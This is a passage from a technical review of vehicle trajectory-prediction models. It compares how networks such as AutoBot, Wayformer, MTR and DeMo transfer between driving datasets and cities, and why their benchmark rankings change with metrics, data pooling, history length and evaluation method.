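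The same experiment shows that a dataset's size is a poor guide to how well it transfers. The training dataset with the lowest divergence was among the three best choices for 83% of the test datasets in Westny and colleagues' experiment, while the largest dataset was among the three best for only 21%. *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (2026) makes a similar argument, using networks trained on 63,000 nuPlan scenarios or 200,000 Argoverse 2 scenarios. It measures how "surprised" each network is by new scenes, not errors in metres, so it is weaker evidence about trajectory prediction.

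### Moving between cities

Datasets differ in more than where they were recorded, so comparing cities within one dataset is a cleaner test of the effect of location. *UniTraj* did this with nuPlan, training AutoBot on 10,000 samples from one city at a time.

| Trained in | Tested in Pittsburgh | Tested in Boston | Tested in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
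| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

The average transfer loss over the six moves is 1.45. AutoBot's average loss between nuScenes and Argoverse 2 at equal size is 1.44, so changing only the city can hurt performance as much as changing the dataset. But each model in the six moves was trained on only one city. nuScenes covers two and Argoverse 2 covers six, which should make models trained on them less sensitive to location.

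*UniTraj* attributes Singapore's poor transfer to its left-hand traffic. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Boston model lost more in Pittsburgh (1.7), where people also drive on the right, than in Singapore (1.3). The Pittsburgh model lost only 0.5 in Boston. Pittsburgh may contain more situations that are rare elsewhere.

Schlauch and colleagues split each benchmark by city and evaluated CoverNet by the final error of its most probable trajectory. Their nuScenes split has 19,629 training examples from Boston and 12,557 from Singapore. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification* (2025) uses the same nuScenes split to test prediction in unfamiliar conditions.

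| Trained on | Tested in Boston | Tested in Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 11.18 ± 0.49 m | 12.77 ± 0.78 m |
| Singapore | 12.76 ± 0.41 m | 11.54 ± 0.80 m |

The increases in error of 1.58 m and 1.23 m are 14% and 11% of the locally trained model's error. CoverNet's average error in the city it had not seen was about 12.8 m, worse than the 11.21 m of a constant-velocity forecast.

Schlauch and colleagues trained single-city models for only two of Argoverse 2's six cities, Palo Alto and Miami, and tested each model on its own city and on the other five together. The Palo Alto model had an error of 12.13 m in Palo Alto and 12.24 m in the other cities, and the Miami model had an error of 10.28 m in Miami and 11.01 m in the other cities. These figures don't measure the transfer loss, because no model trained on the other five cities was tested on the same data.

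Their experiments with random fractions of Argoverse 2 offer a rough substitute. Palo Alto supplies 9,968 training examples. CoverNet's error was 12.33 m after training on about 8,100 random examples from all six cities and 11.43 m after 16,100, so the Palo Alto model's error of 12.24 m in other cities is close to what a model trained on that many random examples would get. Miami supplies 42,214 examples, and training on 48,400 random ones gave an error of 10.41 m, about 0.6 m lower than the Miami model's error in other cities. The random-sample models were tested on slightly different data, which included every city. Even so, moving between US cities within Argoverse 2 seems to add about half a metre or less to CoverNet's error, compared with well over a metre between Boston and Singapore.

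### What the loss may reflect

Moving a model from nuScenes to Argoverse 2 changes the roads, driving customs, track labelling and data format all at once. In the nuPlan test, only the roads and driving customs changed, and that was enough to cause a large loss in performance.

Schlauch and colleagues' results suggest that the shape of the road is the smaller of the two problems. In Boston, 89.8% of predictions from the model trained in Singapore stayed within the drivable area, compared with 90.2% from the model trained in Boston. In Singapore, the figures were 82.0% for the Boston model and 84.9% for the local one. A transferred model therefore keeps its predictions on unfamiliar roads almost as well as a local model does. Its extra error must come mainly from predicting the wrong lane, exit or speed.

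Speed probably matters a lot. Among the simple differences between datasets that Westny and colleagues examined, including dataset size and number of road users, the difference in average speed best predicted transfer, with a rank correlation of 0.62. A car at 50 km/h covers 83 metres in six seconds, compared with 50 metres at 30 km/h. A model that has learned from slow traffic how quickly drivers pull away from a light will predict positions too far back in a faster city, even when it picks the correct lane.

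AutoBot's accuracy fell less across datasets for pedestrians, who depend less on lanes and speed limits, than for vehicles. *UniTraj* trained the model on pedestrians from Argoverse 2 and Waymo, since nuScenes doesn't score them. Training on Waymo instead of Argoverse 2 raised the minFDE on Argoverse 2 by 9% for pedestrians and 42% for vehicles. Training on Argoverse 2 instead of Waymo raised the minFDE on Waymo by 37% for pedestrians and 118% for vehicles. Differences in labelling and format apply to both kinds of road user, so they are unlikely to cause most of the increase for vehicles.

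Labelling may still cause some of the difference in error between datasets. In *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025) trained three kinds of network on Argoverse 2 and on Waymo to predict 4.1 seconds of movement from five seconds of history. They expected the larger Waymo dataset to produce more robust models, but the models trained on Argoverse 2 were more robust. When their own network, EP-Q, was trained on Argoverse 2, the average error of its most probable predicted path was 1.16 m on Argoverse 2 and 1.14 m on Waymo. When it was trained on Waymo, the error was 0.82 m on Waymo and 1.46 m on Argoverse 2.

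Yao and colleagues offer two explanations but leave open which is right. They had earlier found that Waymo's tracks contain less noise, so a model trained on them is exposed to fewer errors in its input. They also extended Waymo's history from 1.1 seconds to five, which may have moved difficult moments, such as the start of a turn, from the future the model must predict into the history it is given. The model would then have trained on easier forecasts than those in Argoverse 2.

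Much of the study's surprising result comes from comparing one model on two tests, because the Waymo test was easier under the study's rules. Comparing two models on the same test gives EP-Q a transfer loss of 0.30 m on Argoverse 2 and 0.32 m on Waymo, which is almost symmetric. This also removes most of the apparent conflict with *UniTraj*, in which Waymo was the better source of training data.

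The data format seems to matter less. A model trained on Argoverse 2 and tested on nuScenes receives interpolated positions, which were absent from its training data. But when Gadzhiev and Morochko gave their network interpolated histories on Argoverse 2, its final error rose by only 7%, whereas AutoBot's transfer loss from Argoverse 2 to nuScenes was 38% at equal size.

One result hints that the way a company records and labels its data plays a larger role. In *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving*, Zong, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained several networks on 35,058 nuPlan scenes from Pittsburgh and tested them on nuScenes, which comes from the same company. AutoBot scored 3.43, almost the same as the 3.36 that *UniTraj* reports for AutoBot trained on nuScenes. Wayformer came close, with 3.30 against 3.06, but MTR was a full point worse.

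This evidence is limited because the nuScenes test had only 150 scenarios. Every miss rate in one of the paper's tables is a multiple of 1/150, so each scenario seems to have had only one target to predict. The usual validation set has 9,041 examples and may have a quite different mix of easy and hard cases.

A comparison within Pittsburgh would better show why models lose accuracy when moved between datasets. Argoverse 2 has 33,391 vehicle examples from the city in its training set, about as many as Zong and colleagues took from nuPlan. If researchers trained one network on each set and tested both on the same Pittsburgh scenes, roads and driving customs would be nearly constant, and most of the remaining loss of accuracy would come from labelling, format and the choice of scenarios. No published study seems to have done this.

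### Methods meant to improve transfer

Recent methods reduce error on unfamiliar data, but most reduce it about as much on familiar data. The table compares each method with a strong alternative from the same paper.

| Method | Trained on | Tested on | Score | Alternative | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerReg+ | Waymo | nuScenes | brier-minFDE | 3.12 (no pre-training) | 2.75 |
| Physics-guided model | nuPlan, Pittsburgh | nuScenes | brier-minFDE | 3.30 (Wayformer) | 2.86 |
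| Physics-guided model | Waymo | nuPlan | brier-minFDE | 2.62 (MTR) | 2.56 |
| EP-Q | Waymo | Argoverse 2 | minFDE at 4.1 s | 1.21 m (QCNet) | 1.20 m |
| Informed CoverNet | Boston | Singapore | most-likely final error | 12.77 m (CoverNet) | 10.95 m |
| Informed CoverNet | Singapore | Boston | most-likely final error | 12.76 m (CoverNet) | 12.18 m |

PerReg+ comes from Messaoud, Cord and Alahi (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Trajectory Prediction Using Dual-Level Representation Learning and Adaptive Prompting*. Before the network learns to forecast, it practises on damaged scenes:

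1. A program hides 90% of the past positions, 97% of the future ones and 75% of the map points, and the network reconstructs whole tracks and lane segments from what is left.
2. A second copy of the network receives the complete scene, including the future. The first copy has to produce a similar summary from the damaged version.
3. After this pre-training, the main network stays fixed. Only its output layer and a small set of extra inputs, called prompts, adapt to the forecasting task, with different prompts for different kinds of scene.

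After training on Waymo, the pre-trained network had an error of 2.75 on nuScenes, lower than the 2.86 of MTR trained on nuScenes itself. Pre-training lowered the network's error by 12% in this test and by 14%, from 3.06 to 2.62, when the network was trained and tested on nuScenes. It improved forecasts in both tests but did not reduce the extra error from training on a different dataset.

Zong and colleagues rely on the fact that cars obey the same physics in every city. Their network estimates how a car will steer and accelerate, and a simple vehicle model turns this into a path. With position $(x, y)$, heading $\theta$, speed $v$, steering angle $\delta$, acceleration $a$ and wheelbase $\ell$, the model is

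$$\dot{x} = v\cos\theta, \qquad \dot{y} = v\sin\theta, \qquad \dot{\theta} = \frac{v \tan\delta}{\ell}, \qquad \dot{v} = a$$

During training, the method also replaces half of the network's map features with random numbers and penalises any change in the forecast. This pushes the network to store the information it needs in the other half, which is meant to hold only what all cities share. The method beat Wayformer by 13% on nuScenes, but it missed only about 11 fewer of the 150 targets there. On nuPlan, where the test had 20,756 scenes, its advantage was 2%.

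Yao and colleagues' model, EP-Q, represents past and future movement as polynomials, smooth curves defined by a few numbers, instead of as lists of points. Such a curve can't follow every wobble in a noisy track. They also train EP-Q to forecast all road users in a scene, not just the focal agent. They report that its minFDE rose by 49% on Argoverse 2, compared with 74% for QCNet. But QCNet started from a lower error, and the two models' final errors differed by less than 2 cm. EP-Q's practical advantage is that it is much smaller, with 345,000 parameters to QCNet's 7.6 million.

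The informed CoverNet of Schlauch and colleagues first learns which trajectories stay on the road. It also has a new final layer that estimates the model's uncertainty. Most of the gain in Singapore came from this layer, which alone lowered the error to 11.27 m. Adding the road training lowered the error by another 0.3 m in Singapore and by almost nothing in Boston, which fits the finding that transferred models already keep to the road.

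*Interaction-Merged Motion Planning* (2025) describes another approach from earlier work, which represents motion relative to a reference path, such as the centre of a lane. A car following a bend and one following a straight road then have similar coordinates, so the network doesn't have to learn each road shape separately.

If some local data is available, the simplest remedy is to fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on that data. Schumann and colleagues trained models on Argoverse 2 and tested them on rounD, a set of drone recordings of German roundabouts. The models did much worse than those trained on rounD. After fine-tuning on a small part of rounD, they matched and sometimes beat models trained on it from scratch, which took far more computation. FJMP was comparable to Wayformer on Argoverse 2 but much worse on rounD.

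A model fine-tuned on a second dataset loses some of its accuracy on the first. When *UniTraj* trained AutoBot on 30,000 Waymo samples and then fine-tuned it on Argoverse 2, the model's brier-minFDE improved by 0.92 on Argoverse 2 and worsened by 0.52 on Waymo. In the opposite order, it improved by 2.06 on Waymo and worsened by 0.98 on Argoverse 2. A company that fine-tunes its model for each new city would have to keep a separate model for each one or keep including the old data in the training.

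## Why does a model that leads on one benchmark not always lead on the other?

DeMo, a recent forecasting network, does better than MTR on Argoverse 2 but worse on nuScenes. On the Argoverse 2 test set, *SHARP* lists a brier-minFDE of 1.84 for DeMo and 1.98 for MTR. On nuScenes, Pei and colleagues list a five-mode minADE of 1.22 m for DeMo, while *UniTraj* reports 0.96 m for the version of MTR it trained. These results aren't directly comparable, because the benchmarks rank models by different scores, the nuScenes version of MTR had extra training data, and DeMo's usual way of processing a long history doesn't suit the two seconds that nuScenes provides.

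AutoBot, Wayformer and MTR, trained under the same rules on both datasets, make it possible to examine most of these causes separately.

### How the three networks work

All three are transformers, networks that rely on an operation called attention. For each element of a scene, such as a car's past position or a piece of lane, attention computes a weight for every other element and adds up their features, scaled by those weights. When the network predicts the movement of a car approaching a junction, a vehicle about to cross that car's path should get a large weight and a parked car a small one.

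The networks also produce the same kind of output. For each mode and each future step, they give a bell-shaped probability distribution over positions on the road, with a centre $\mu_t$, a spread $\sigma_t$ in each direction and a correlation $\rho_t$ between the two directions. The training loss for a mode is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p\left(y_t \mid \mu_t, \sigma_t, \rho_t\right)$$

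The loss is large when the true position is far from the centre relative to the predicted spread. A network can therefore lower its loss in uncertain cases by predicting a wide spread, but minADE and minFDE use only the centres.

AutoBot has 1.5 million parameters and alternates between attention across time steps and attention across road users. It treats the road users as a set, so listing them in a different order doesn't change the prediction for any of them.

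Wayformer, with 16.5 million parameters, applies separate attention steps to the road users, the lanes and the points along each path, and combines the results. A small set of learned vectors, called latent queries, summarizes the information so that later layers process fewer elements. During training, the loss above applies only to the mode closest to the true path, and a second loss trains the network to give that mode a high probability. Wayformer's developers did not release their code, so *UniTraj* uses its own implementation.

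MTR has 60.1 million parameters and starts from a set of intention points spread over the area the target could reach. For the car at the junction, one point might lie on the road straight ahead and another in the side street to the right. Each point has two learned vectors, one that represents the rough destination and one that refines the path towards it over several layers. MTR also learns to predict the future positions and speeds of surrounding road users, which helps it take their reactions into account.

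Thuremella and colleagues measured the time for one prediction on a data-centre GPU. AutoBot took 21 milliseconds, Wayformer 17 and MTR 64.

### Different scores, different orders

The table compares the three networks when each is trained and tested on the same dataset. The first four scores come from *UniTraj* and use six modes. The most-likely errors come from Thuremella and colleagues, who ran the networks with *UniTraj*'s software.

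| Score | Dataset | AutoBot | Wayformer | MTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brier-minFDE | nuScenes | 3.36 | 3.06 | 2.86 |
| | Argoverse 2 | 2.51 | 2.38 | 2.08 |
| minFDE | nuScenes | 2.62 m | 2.50 m | 2.33 m |
| | Argoverse 2 | 1.70 m | 1.75 m | 1.68 m |
| minADE | nuScenes | 1.21 m | 1.04 m | 1.06 m |
| | Argoverse 2 | 0.85 m | 0.85 m | 0.85 m |
| Miss rate | nuScenes | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| | Argoverse 2 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
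| Most-likely average error | nuScenes | 3.23 m | 2.49 m | 2.55 m |
| | Argoverse 2 | 2.46 m | 2.50 m | 1.94 m |
| Most-likely final error | nuScenes | 8.08 m | 6.77 m | 6.59 m |
| | Argoverse 2 | 6.27 m | 6.36 m | 4.75 m |

MTR ranks first on both datasets by brier-minFDE, followed by Wayformer and then AutoBot. The ranking differs between datasets by the average error of each model's most likely prediction: Wayformer leads on nuScenes, with MTR 6 cm behind and AutoBot last, while MTR leads on Argoverse 2 by half a metre and AutoBot is second. AutoBot, the smallest network, has the lowest miss rate on both datasets, by small margins.

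Ranking models by each dataset's own headline score is enough to change the leader. Wayformer has the lowest minADE on nuScenes, and MTR has the lowest brier-minFDE on Argoverse 2. But Wayformer leads by only 2 cm on nuScenes, less than the 7 cm difference between two apparently identical AutoBot runs in *UniTraj*.

Subtracting minFDE from brier-minFDE leaves the confidence penalty, which shows how much of MTR's lead over AutoBot comes from better probabilities. On Argoverse 2, MTR leads by 0.43 in brier-minFDE, of which 0.02 comes from distance error and 0.41 from the penalty. On nuScenes, it leads by 0.50, with 0.29 from distance error and 0.21 from the penalty. So on Argoverse 2, the best of AutoBot's six paths is about as accurate as the best of MTR's, and the networks differ mainly in how well they assign probabilities to their paths.

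AutoBot is bad at estimating how likely each of its six predicted trajectories is. If it had given all six equal probability, it would have scored 2.39 on Argoverse 2 instead of 2.51 (lower is better). It probably often gives one trajectory most of the probability when another turns out to be closer to the actual path.

Wayformer's results are the hardest to explain. The average error of the most probable path is 24% lower on Argoverse 2 than on nuScenes for both AutoBot and MTR, but almost the same for Wayformer (2.50 m against 2.49 m). Wayformer's minFDE is 30% lower on Argoverse 2, so the best of its six paths is much more accurate there, but the most probable one isn't. Thuremella and colleagues note that Wayformer's paths are widely spread and that the most probable one is not always the closest. MTR's paths lie closer together, and the most probable one is often very accurate.

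This weakness may belong to *UniTraj*'s version of Wayformer and not to the original design. On Waymo's dataset, that version had a lower minFDE than MTR (1.15 m against 1.24 m) but a much worse mean average precision (0.26 against 0.41, where higher is better). Mean average precision is Waymo's main score, and it penalises a model for giving wrong paths a high probability. *UniTraj* attributes the poor result to unpublished details of the original. Part of the change in ranking between nuScenes and Argoverse 2 may therefore come from an imperfect copy of Wayformer.

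### Does a larger network need a larger dataset?

Thuremella and colleagues attribute MTR's lead on Argoverse 2 to its size, since a network with 60 million parameters can learn more from 180,000 examples than a smaller one can. Their figures only partly support this. The average error of MTR's most likely prediction is 21% lower than AutoBot's on both datasets, though its advantage in final error grows from 18% on nuScenes to 24% on Argoverse 2. But Wayformer, which has 11 times as many parameters as AutoBot, loses its entire advantage on Argoverse 2, the larger dataset.

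Boulton and colleagues trained CoverNet on nuScenes and on the first Argoverse dataset, using preset trajectory lists of three lengths. Because they compared versions of a single design, their results give a clearer view of the effect of list length.

| Precision of the list | Argoverse: length | Most-likely average error | nuScenes: length | Most-likely average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 682 | 1.94 m | 946 | 4.60 m |
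| 2 m | 1,571 | 1.85 m | 2,339 | 4.60 m |
| 1 m | 5,077 | 1.75 m | 9,909 | 6.10 m |

The longest list gave the best result on Argoverse and the worst on nuScenes, where even a constant-velocity forecast, with an error of 4.11 m, did better than all three lists. Boulton and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which a network learns quirks of its training examples instead of general patterns. Argoverse has more than six times as many training examples as nuScenes.

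Their results for MultiPath, a network that picks a preset path and then adjusts it, show a similar pattern. Its five-mode minADE was best with 682 preset paths on Argoverse but with only 64 on nuScenes, so tuning it on one dataset would have given a poor setting for the other. The amount of data may not be the only cause, because the model predicted three seconds ahead on Argoverse and six on nuScenes.

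### Training on all the data at once

If nuScenes limits large networks mainly because it is small, adding data from other datasets should help those networks most. *UniTraj* tested this by training each network on nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and Waymo together, about two million examples in all. The table gives the brier-minFDE before and after the datasets were combined.

| Network | nuScenes: own data | nuScenes: all data | Argoverse 2: own data | Argoverse 2: all data |
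|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBot | 3.36 | 3.07 | 2.51 | 2.54 |
| Wayformer | 3.06 | 2.32 | 2.38 | 2.12 |
| MTR | 2.86 | 2.27 | 2.08 | 1.99 |

On nuScenes, the error fell by 24% for Wayformer and 21% for MTR, but by only 9% for AutoBot. On Argoverse 2, the gains were much smaller, and AutoBot got slightly worse. This supports the idea that training on nuScenes alone leaves some of the larger networks' capacity unused.

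Pooled training also makes the three networks rank in nearly the same order on both datasets. Wayformer has the lowest minFDE and minADE on both, followed by MTR and AutoBot, while MTR still has the lowest brier-minFDE on both. Only the miss rate still gives different orders, because of a difference of one percentage point between AutoBot and MTR on Argoverse 2. With the same training data, the ranking depends more on the score used than on the test dataset.

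Training on the pooled data moved MTR to first place on the nuScenes leaderboard and AutoBot from 19th to 11th, with no change to either network's design. AutoBot's minADE fell from 1.37 m to 1.26 m. A model's position on the leaderboard therefore partly reflects how much outside data its team used.

The same method would gain less on Argoverse 2. MTR, with a score of 1.98, ties for 15th among the 19 published methods that *SHARP* lists for the Argoverse 2 test set. If pooled data improved that score by the 4% that *UniTraj* measured, it would fall to about 1.90, still only around the middle of the list. This estimate is rough because *UniTraj* tested only vehicles and used two seconds of history.

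*UniTraj* breaks down MTR's improvement on nuScenes by type of path and by Kalman difficulty, which is the distance between the true endpoint and the one predicted by a simple extrapolation.

| nuScenes examples | MTR trained on nuScenes | MTR trained on all data |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 2.15 | 2.23 |
| Straight | 2.58 | 2.31 |
| Left turn | 4.85 | 2.82 |
| Right turn | 4.82 | 3.53 |
| Left U-turn | 5.17 | 2.10 |
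| Right U-turn | 8.13 | 2.98 |
| Kalman difficulty below 30 m | 2.73 | 2.23 |
| Kalman difficulty 30 to 50 m | 4.52 | 2.97 |
| Kalman difficulty 50 to 100 m | 4.25 | 4.20 |

Predictions improved far more for turns than for straight paths, probably because Waymo's dataset has about twice the share of turns. The U-turn figures come from very few examples. *UniTraj* states that predictions improved for every type of path, but its figures show that they got slightly worse for stationary cars, by 0.08, which is small enough to be chance.

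The hardest group barely improved, even though the training set was over 60 times larger. If the input leaves out the cause of a stop, such as a red light, more training data may not help a model predict that a fast car will stop.

### Where each network fails

Large errors on a few examples strongly influence the ranking. Thuremella and colleagues sorted the examples by the error of each network's most likely prediction and averaged the worst tenth. That tenth accounts for about 30% of a network's total error on nuScenes and about 34% on Argoverse 2. The table gives average errors over the six seconds.

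| Forecast | nuScenes: all | nuScenes: hardest 10% | Argoverse 2: all | Argoverse 2: hardest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBot | 3.23 m | 9.47 m | 2.46 m | 8.31 m |
| Wayformer | 2.49 m | 7.80 m | 2.50 m | 8.67 m |
| MTR | 2.55 m | 7.67 m | 1.94 m | 6.82 m |
| Weighted average of all three | 2.25 m | 6.68 m | 1.87 m | 6.31 m |

MTR does best on its hardest cases on both datasets, but it leads the next network by 2% on nuScenes and 18% on Argoverse 2. AutoBot again moves from last to second.

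The three networks often fail on different examples. Of the hardest tenth of examples for each network, only 15% to 18% are also in the hardest tenth for both of the others, and about a third are in neither. That is little overlap for networks with such similar designs and the same training data. But if their errors were unrelated, only 1% of each hard set would be common to all three, so some situations are hard for all of these networks.

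On the nuScenes examples that are hardest for MTR, AutoBot has an average error of 5.33 m and Wayformer 4.90 m, compared with about 7.5 m for MTR. Because these examples were selected for MTR's large errors, MTR is bound to do badly on them, partly through bad luck, so the comparison doesn't show that the smaller networks handle difficult traffic better. For example, if a driver is equally likely to go straight or turn right, and MTR ranks going straight first while Wayformer ranks the turn first, one of them will have a large error whatever the driver does.

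Thuremella and colleagues suggest that some of the differences come from how closely each model follows the lanes. From plotted examples, they conclude that Wayformer and MTR keep to the lane lines. AutoBot often strays from them, which makes it less accurate overall but better at sharp turns and irregular paths. They think AutoBot may be too small to make full use of the map.

*UniTraj*'s breakdown of Waymo results by path type gives this only limited support. AutoBot has a lower brier-minFDE than MTR on left U-turns (4.32 against 4.58) and on paths that shift to the left or right without a full turn. MTR is better on ordinary turns in both directions and much better on right U-turns (5.96 against 8.06). Lane-following tendencies also can't easily explain why models rank differently on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, because the two datasets have similar shares of straight paths and turns.

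### Averaging the three networks

Because the networks fail on different examples, Thuremella and colleagues combined them without any further training. They took the most probable path $\hat{y}_i$ from each network, with its probability $c_i$, and calculated a weighted average:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_i \tilde{c}_i \, \hat{y}_i, \qquad \tilde{c}_i = \frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}$$

On nuScenes, the combination's average and final errors were both 10% lower than those of the best single network. Thuremella and colleagues also report a gain of about 10% on Argoverse 2, but only on the hardest few per cent of examples. Over all examples, the combination's average error was 4% lower than MTR's, and its final error was 1% lower. Adding AutoBot to a pair of Wayformer and MTR made the overall result slightly worse.

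MTR also does worse than the average of two smaller networks, AutoBot and Wayformer, on nuScenes but better on Argoverse 2. On nuScenes, the average has an error of 2.50 m, just below MTR's 2.55 m. On Argoverse 2, its error is 2.33 m and MTR's is 1.94 m. Combining networks therefore helps most when no single network is clearly better than the others.

Averaging works when the networks agree on the manoeuvre but differ on its exact path. It fails when one network predicts a right turn and another predicts driving straight on, because the average then runs between the two roads. Thuremella and colleagues propose a confidence score to flag such cases:

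$$c_{\text{final}} = \frac{1}{1 + \det(\Sigma)}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the weighted covariance of the three predicted positions, a two-by-two matrix that describes their spread in each direction. The score reflects many disagreements about direction but can fail to reflect disagreements about speed. If three forecasts put a car 20, 35 and 50 metres along the same straight road, the positions lie on one line, so the determinant is zero and the confidence is 1. A planner would then treat a very uncertain stopping distance as certain.

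### How the length of the history changes the order

Argoverse 2 gives models five seconds of history, and some networks depend on having all of it. DeMo and an earlier network, RealMotion, process the history as a stream. They read it in three overlapping windows of three seconds, each starting one second after the previous one, and carry information from each window to the next.

*SHARP* tested both with less history on the Argoverse 2 validation set, using the same prediction time and six-second horizon. Its own network reads one-second windows and learns to predict with and without information from earlier windows. The table gives the brier-minFDE.

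| History | RealMotion | DeMo | SHARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 1.94 | 1.86 | 1.82 |
| 4 s | 2.04 | 2.06 | 1.89 |
| 3 s | 2.32 | 2.48 | 2.09 |

DeMo is better than RealMotion with the full history but worse with three seconds of history. The order of two models can therefore change even when the scenarios and the metric stay the same. The test exaggerates this effect, because both models were trained only on three steps and would probably do better if retrained for a shorter history.

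nuScenes provides two seconds of history, which is shorter than one of DeMo's windows. DeMo's published nuScenes result comes from a version without streaming, one of the features that helped it on Argoverse 2.

A longer history also helps less on nuScenes. Extending the SHARP network's history from half a second to two seconds lowered its five-mode minADE there by 4%, from 1.18 m to 1.13 m. On Argoverse 2, going from one second to five lowered its six-mode minADE by 16%, from 0.76 m to 0.64 m. The two extensions differ in length, but a longer one can't be tested on nuScenes. A network that is good at using past motion therefore benefits less from that ability on nuScenes.

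### Does the horizon matter?

The value of modelling how road users react to each other depends on how far ahead a network predicts. Park, Ryu and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Future Relationship Reasoning for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction*, added a module for this to a standard network. It first estimates the probability $\tau_{i,m,t}$ that vehicle $i$ will be on lane segment $m$ at future step $t$, and spreads some of this probability to neighbouring segments. It then calculates how likely two vehicles are to be close together:

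$$R_{ij,t} = \sum_{m} \tilde{\tau}_{i,m,t} \, \tilde{\tau}_{j,m,t}$$

If two cars each have a 50% chance of being on the same segment at the same moment and have no other segment in common, the value is 0.25. The module uses these values and the vehicles' past motion to sample one of several possible interactions, such as one driver waiting for the other or going first. A version that used only past motion did no better than the standard network, so the gain came from estimating where the vehicles would go.

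| Dataset and horizon | Standard network | With the module | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, 6 s | 3.23 m | 2.89 m | 10.5% |
| nuScenes, 3 s | 1.26 m | 1.19 m | 5.6% |
| First Argoverse dataset, 3 s | 1.41 m | 1.33 m | 5.7% |

The figures are average errors for a single predicted path. The module helped about half as much at three seconds as at six, and the three-second result on nuScenes almost matches the result on the first Argoverse dataset. This is good evidence that the prediction horizon, rather than the traffic, caused the difference between those two datasets. The horizon can't explain a change in model rankings between nuScenes and Argoverse 2, because both use six seconds.

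The prediction horizon can still have an indirect effect, because the main Argoverse 2 score measures distance from the true path only at the endpoint, where drivers' reactions to one another have had the most time to affect their movement. In Park and colleagues' test on nuScenes, the module reduced the average error of a single path by 10.5% and the final error by 13%. All else being equal, better modelling of interactions should therefore raise a method slightly further in the Argoverse 2 ranking than in the nuScenes ranking.

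### The leading methods in 2025 and 2026

Few leading methods have published standard test scores on both benchmarks. The table lists some methods that lead on at least one benchmark, along with older methods for comparison. FiM is Pei and colleagues' network, and FRM is the network with Park and colleagues' interaction module.

| Method | nuScenes: minADE, 5 modes | Argoverse 2: brier-minFDE, 6 modes |
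|---|---|---|
| FiM | 0.88 m | – |
| MTR | 0.96 m (with pooled data) | 1.98 |
| Goal-LBP | 1.02 m | – |
| SHARP | 1.13 m | 1.83 |
| FRM | 1.18 m | 2.47 |
| DeMo | 1.22 m | 1.84 |
| Trajectory Mamba | – | 1.89 |
| QCNet | – | 1.91 |

FiM had the best nuScenes score when Pei and colleagues published it in 2025. It divides the area around the target into a grid and learns from recorded driving which cells drivers prefer. It then samples likely sequences of cells and uses them to guide the predicted paths. On Argoverse 2, Pei and colleagues report only their own test on the validation set, with a three-second horizon. In that test, FiM had a brier-minFDE of 1.13, compared with 1.17 for DeMo and 1.18 for QCNet. FiM's lead over DeMo was 3% there and 28% on nuScenes, though the two leads are measured with different metrics.

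On the Argoverse 2 test set, SHARP has the lowest brier-minFDE of the published single models listed in its paper. DeMo has a lower minFDE (1.17 m against 1.19 m), minADE and miss rate, so SHARP's lead over DeMo comes from better probabilities. Eleven of the 19 listed methods have a brier-minFDE between 1.83 and 1.89, so a small improvement can move a method up several places.

FRM beats DeMo by 4 cm on nuScenes, but DeMo beats FRM on Argoverse 2, where its score is 26% lower. Much of this reversal depends on which metric is the headline score. Among the 11 methods that *SHARP* compares on nuScenes, excluding FiM and the MTR model trained on pooled data, DeMo is ninth by minADE but third by miss rate and by the final error of its most probable path. Goal-LBP has the best minADE of the 11 but the worst final error for its most probable path, 9.20 m compared with 6.02 m for SHARP.

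Ranking the nuScenes models by miss rate would also change the top places. MTR with pooled data has a much lower minADE than DeMo, but both have a miss rate of 0.43. SHARP has the lowest miss rate, 0.28, followed by FiM with 0.31 and Goal-LBP with 0.32.

Much recent work on leading models leaves out nuScenes. *Trajectory Mamba* (Huang, Cheng and Wang, 2025) replaces much of the attention in a forecasting network with an operation that needs less computation, and reports results on the two Argoverse datasets. *MoCAR* (2026), which predicts motion as a sequence of compact codes, roughly equals DeMo on the Argoverse 2 test set and also reports results only on the Argoverse datasets. *Driving, Fast or Slow?* (2026) uses DeMo, QCNet and Polaris to represent the recent state of the art on Argoverse 2.

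Papers that report both benchmarks may compare their method with weaker rivals on one of them. *Context-aware Attention-based Gaussian Mixture Models for Vehicular Trajectory Prediction* (2026) presents a small network that beats CoverNet, a 2019 design, on nuScenes and comes close to BANet, the 2022 challenge winner, on Argoverse 2. Neither result would put the network near the top in 2026, and beating CoverNet is much easier than coming close to BANet.

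Researchers can now score new results without a leaderboard server because the labels for both standard test sets are public. A paper that reported every score on both datasets would show whether its method leads by more than one measure.

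## Do more accurate predictions make a car drive better?

According to Bouzidi and colleagues, the prediction errors of the first and hundredth entries on the Argoverse 2 leaderboard differ by less than 15 cm. On Waymo's leaderboard, the top 20 entries are within 8 cm of each other. The models behind these scores differ in size by millions of parameters, and larger models need more computing power in the car. The extra computing power is justified only if forecasts that are a few centimetres more accurate also lead to better driving. Several groups have tested this by connecting prediction models to planners in a simulator. Their results suggest that a car needs reasonable forecasts to drive well, but that small differences in accuracy don't reliably predict which model will lead to the best driving.

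### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

nuScenes and Argoverse 2 both use open-loop evaluation, in which the forecast has no effect on what happens next. In closed-loop evaluation, a planner uses the forecast to steer a simulated car, and the simulator calculates where everyone is a fraction of a second later. The model then makes a new forecast from the new situation, and the cycle repeats until the scenario ends. The score depends on the drive, including collisions, progress and comfort.

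Suppose the ego vehicle is waiting in the side street on the right to turn right onto the main road, as the car from the earlier example approaches the junction. If the model wrongly predicts that the car will turn into the side street, the planner may make the ego vehicle pull out in front of it. If the model wrongly predicts that the car will go straight on, the ego vehicle waits a few seconds unnecessarily. minFDE scores these two errors equally if they are the same distance in metres, even though only the first can cause a crash.

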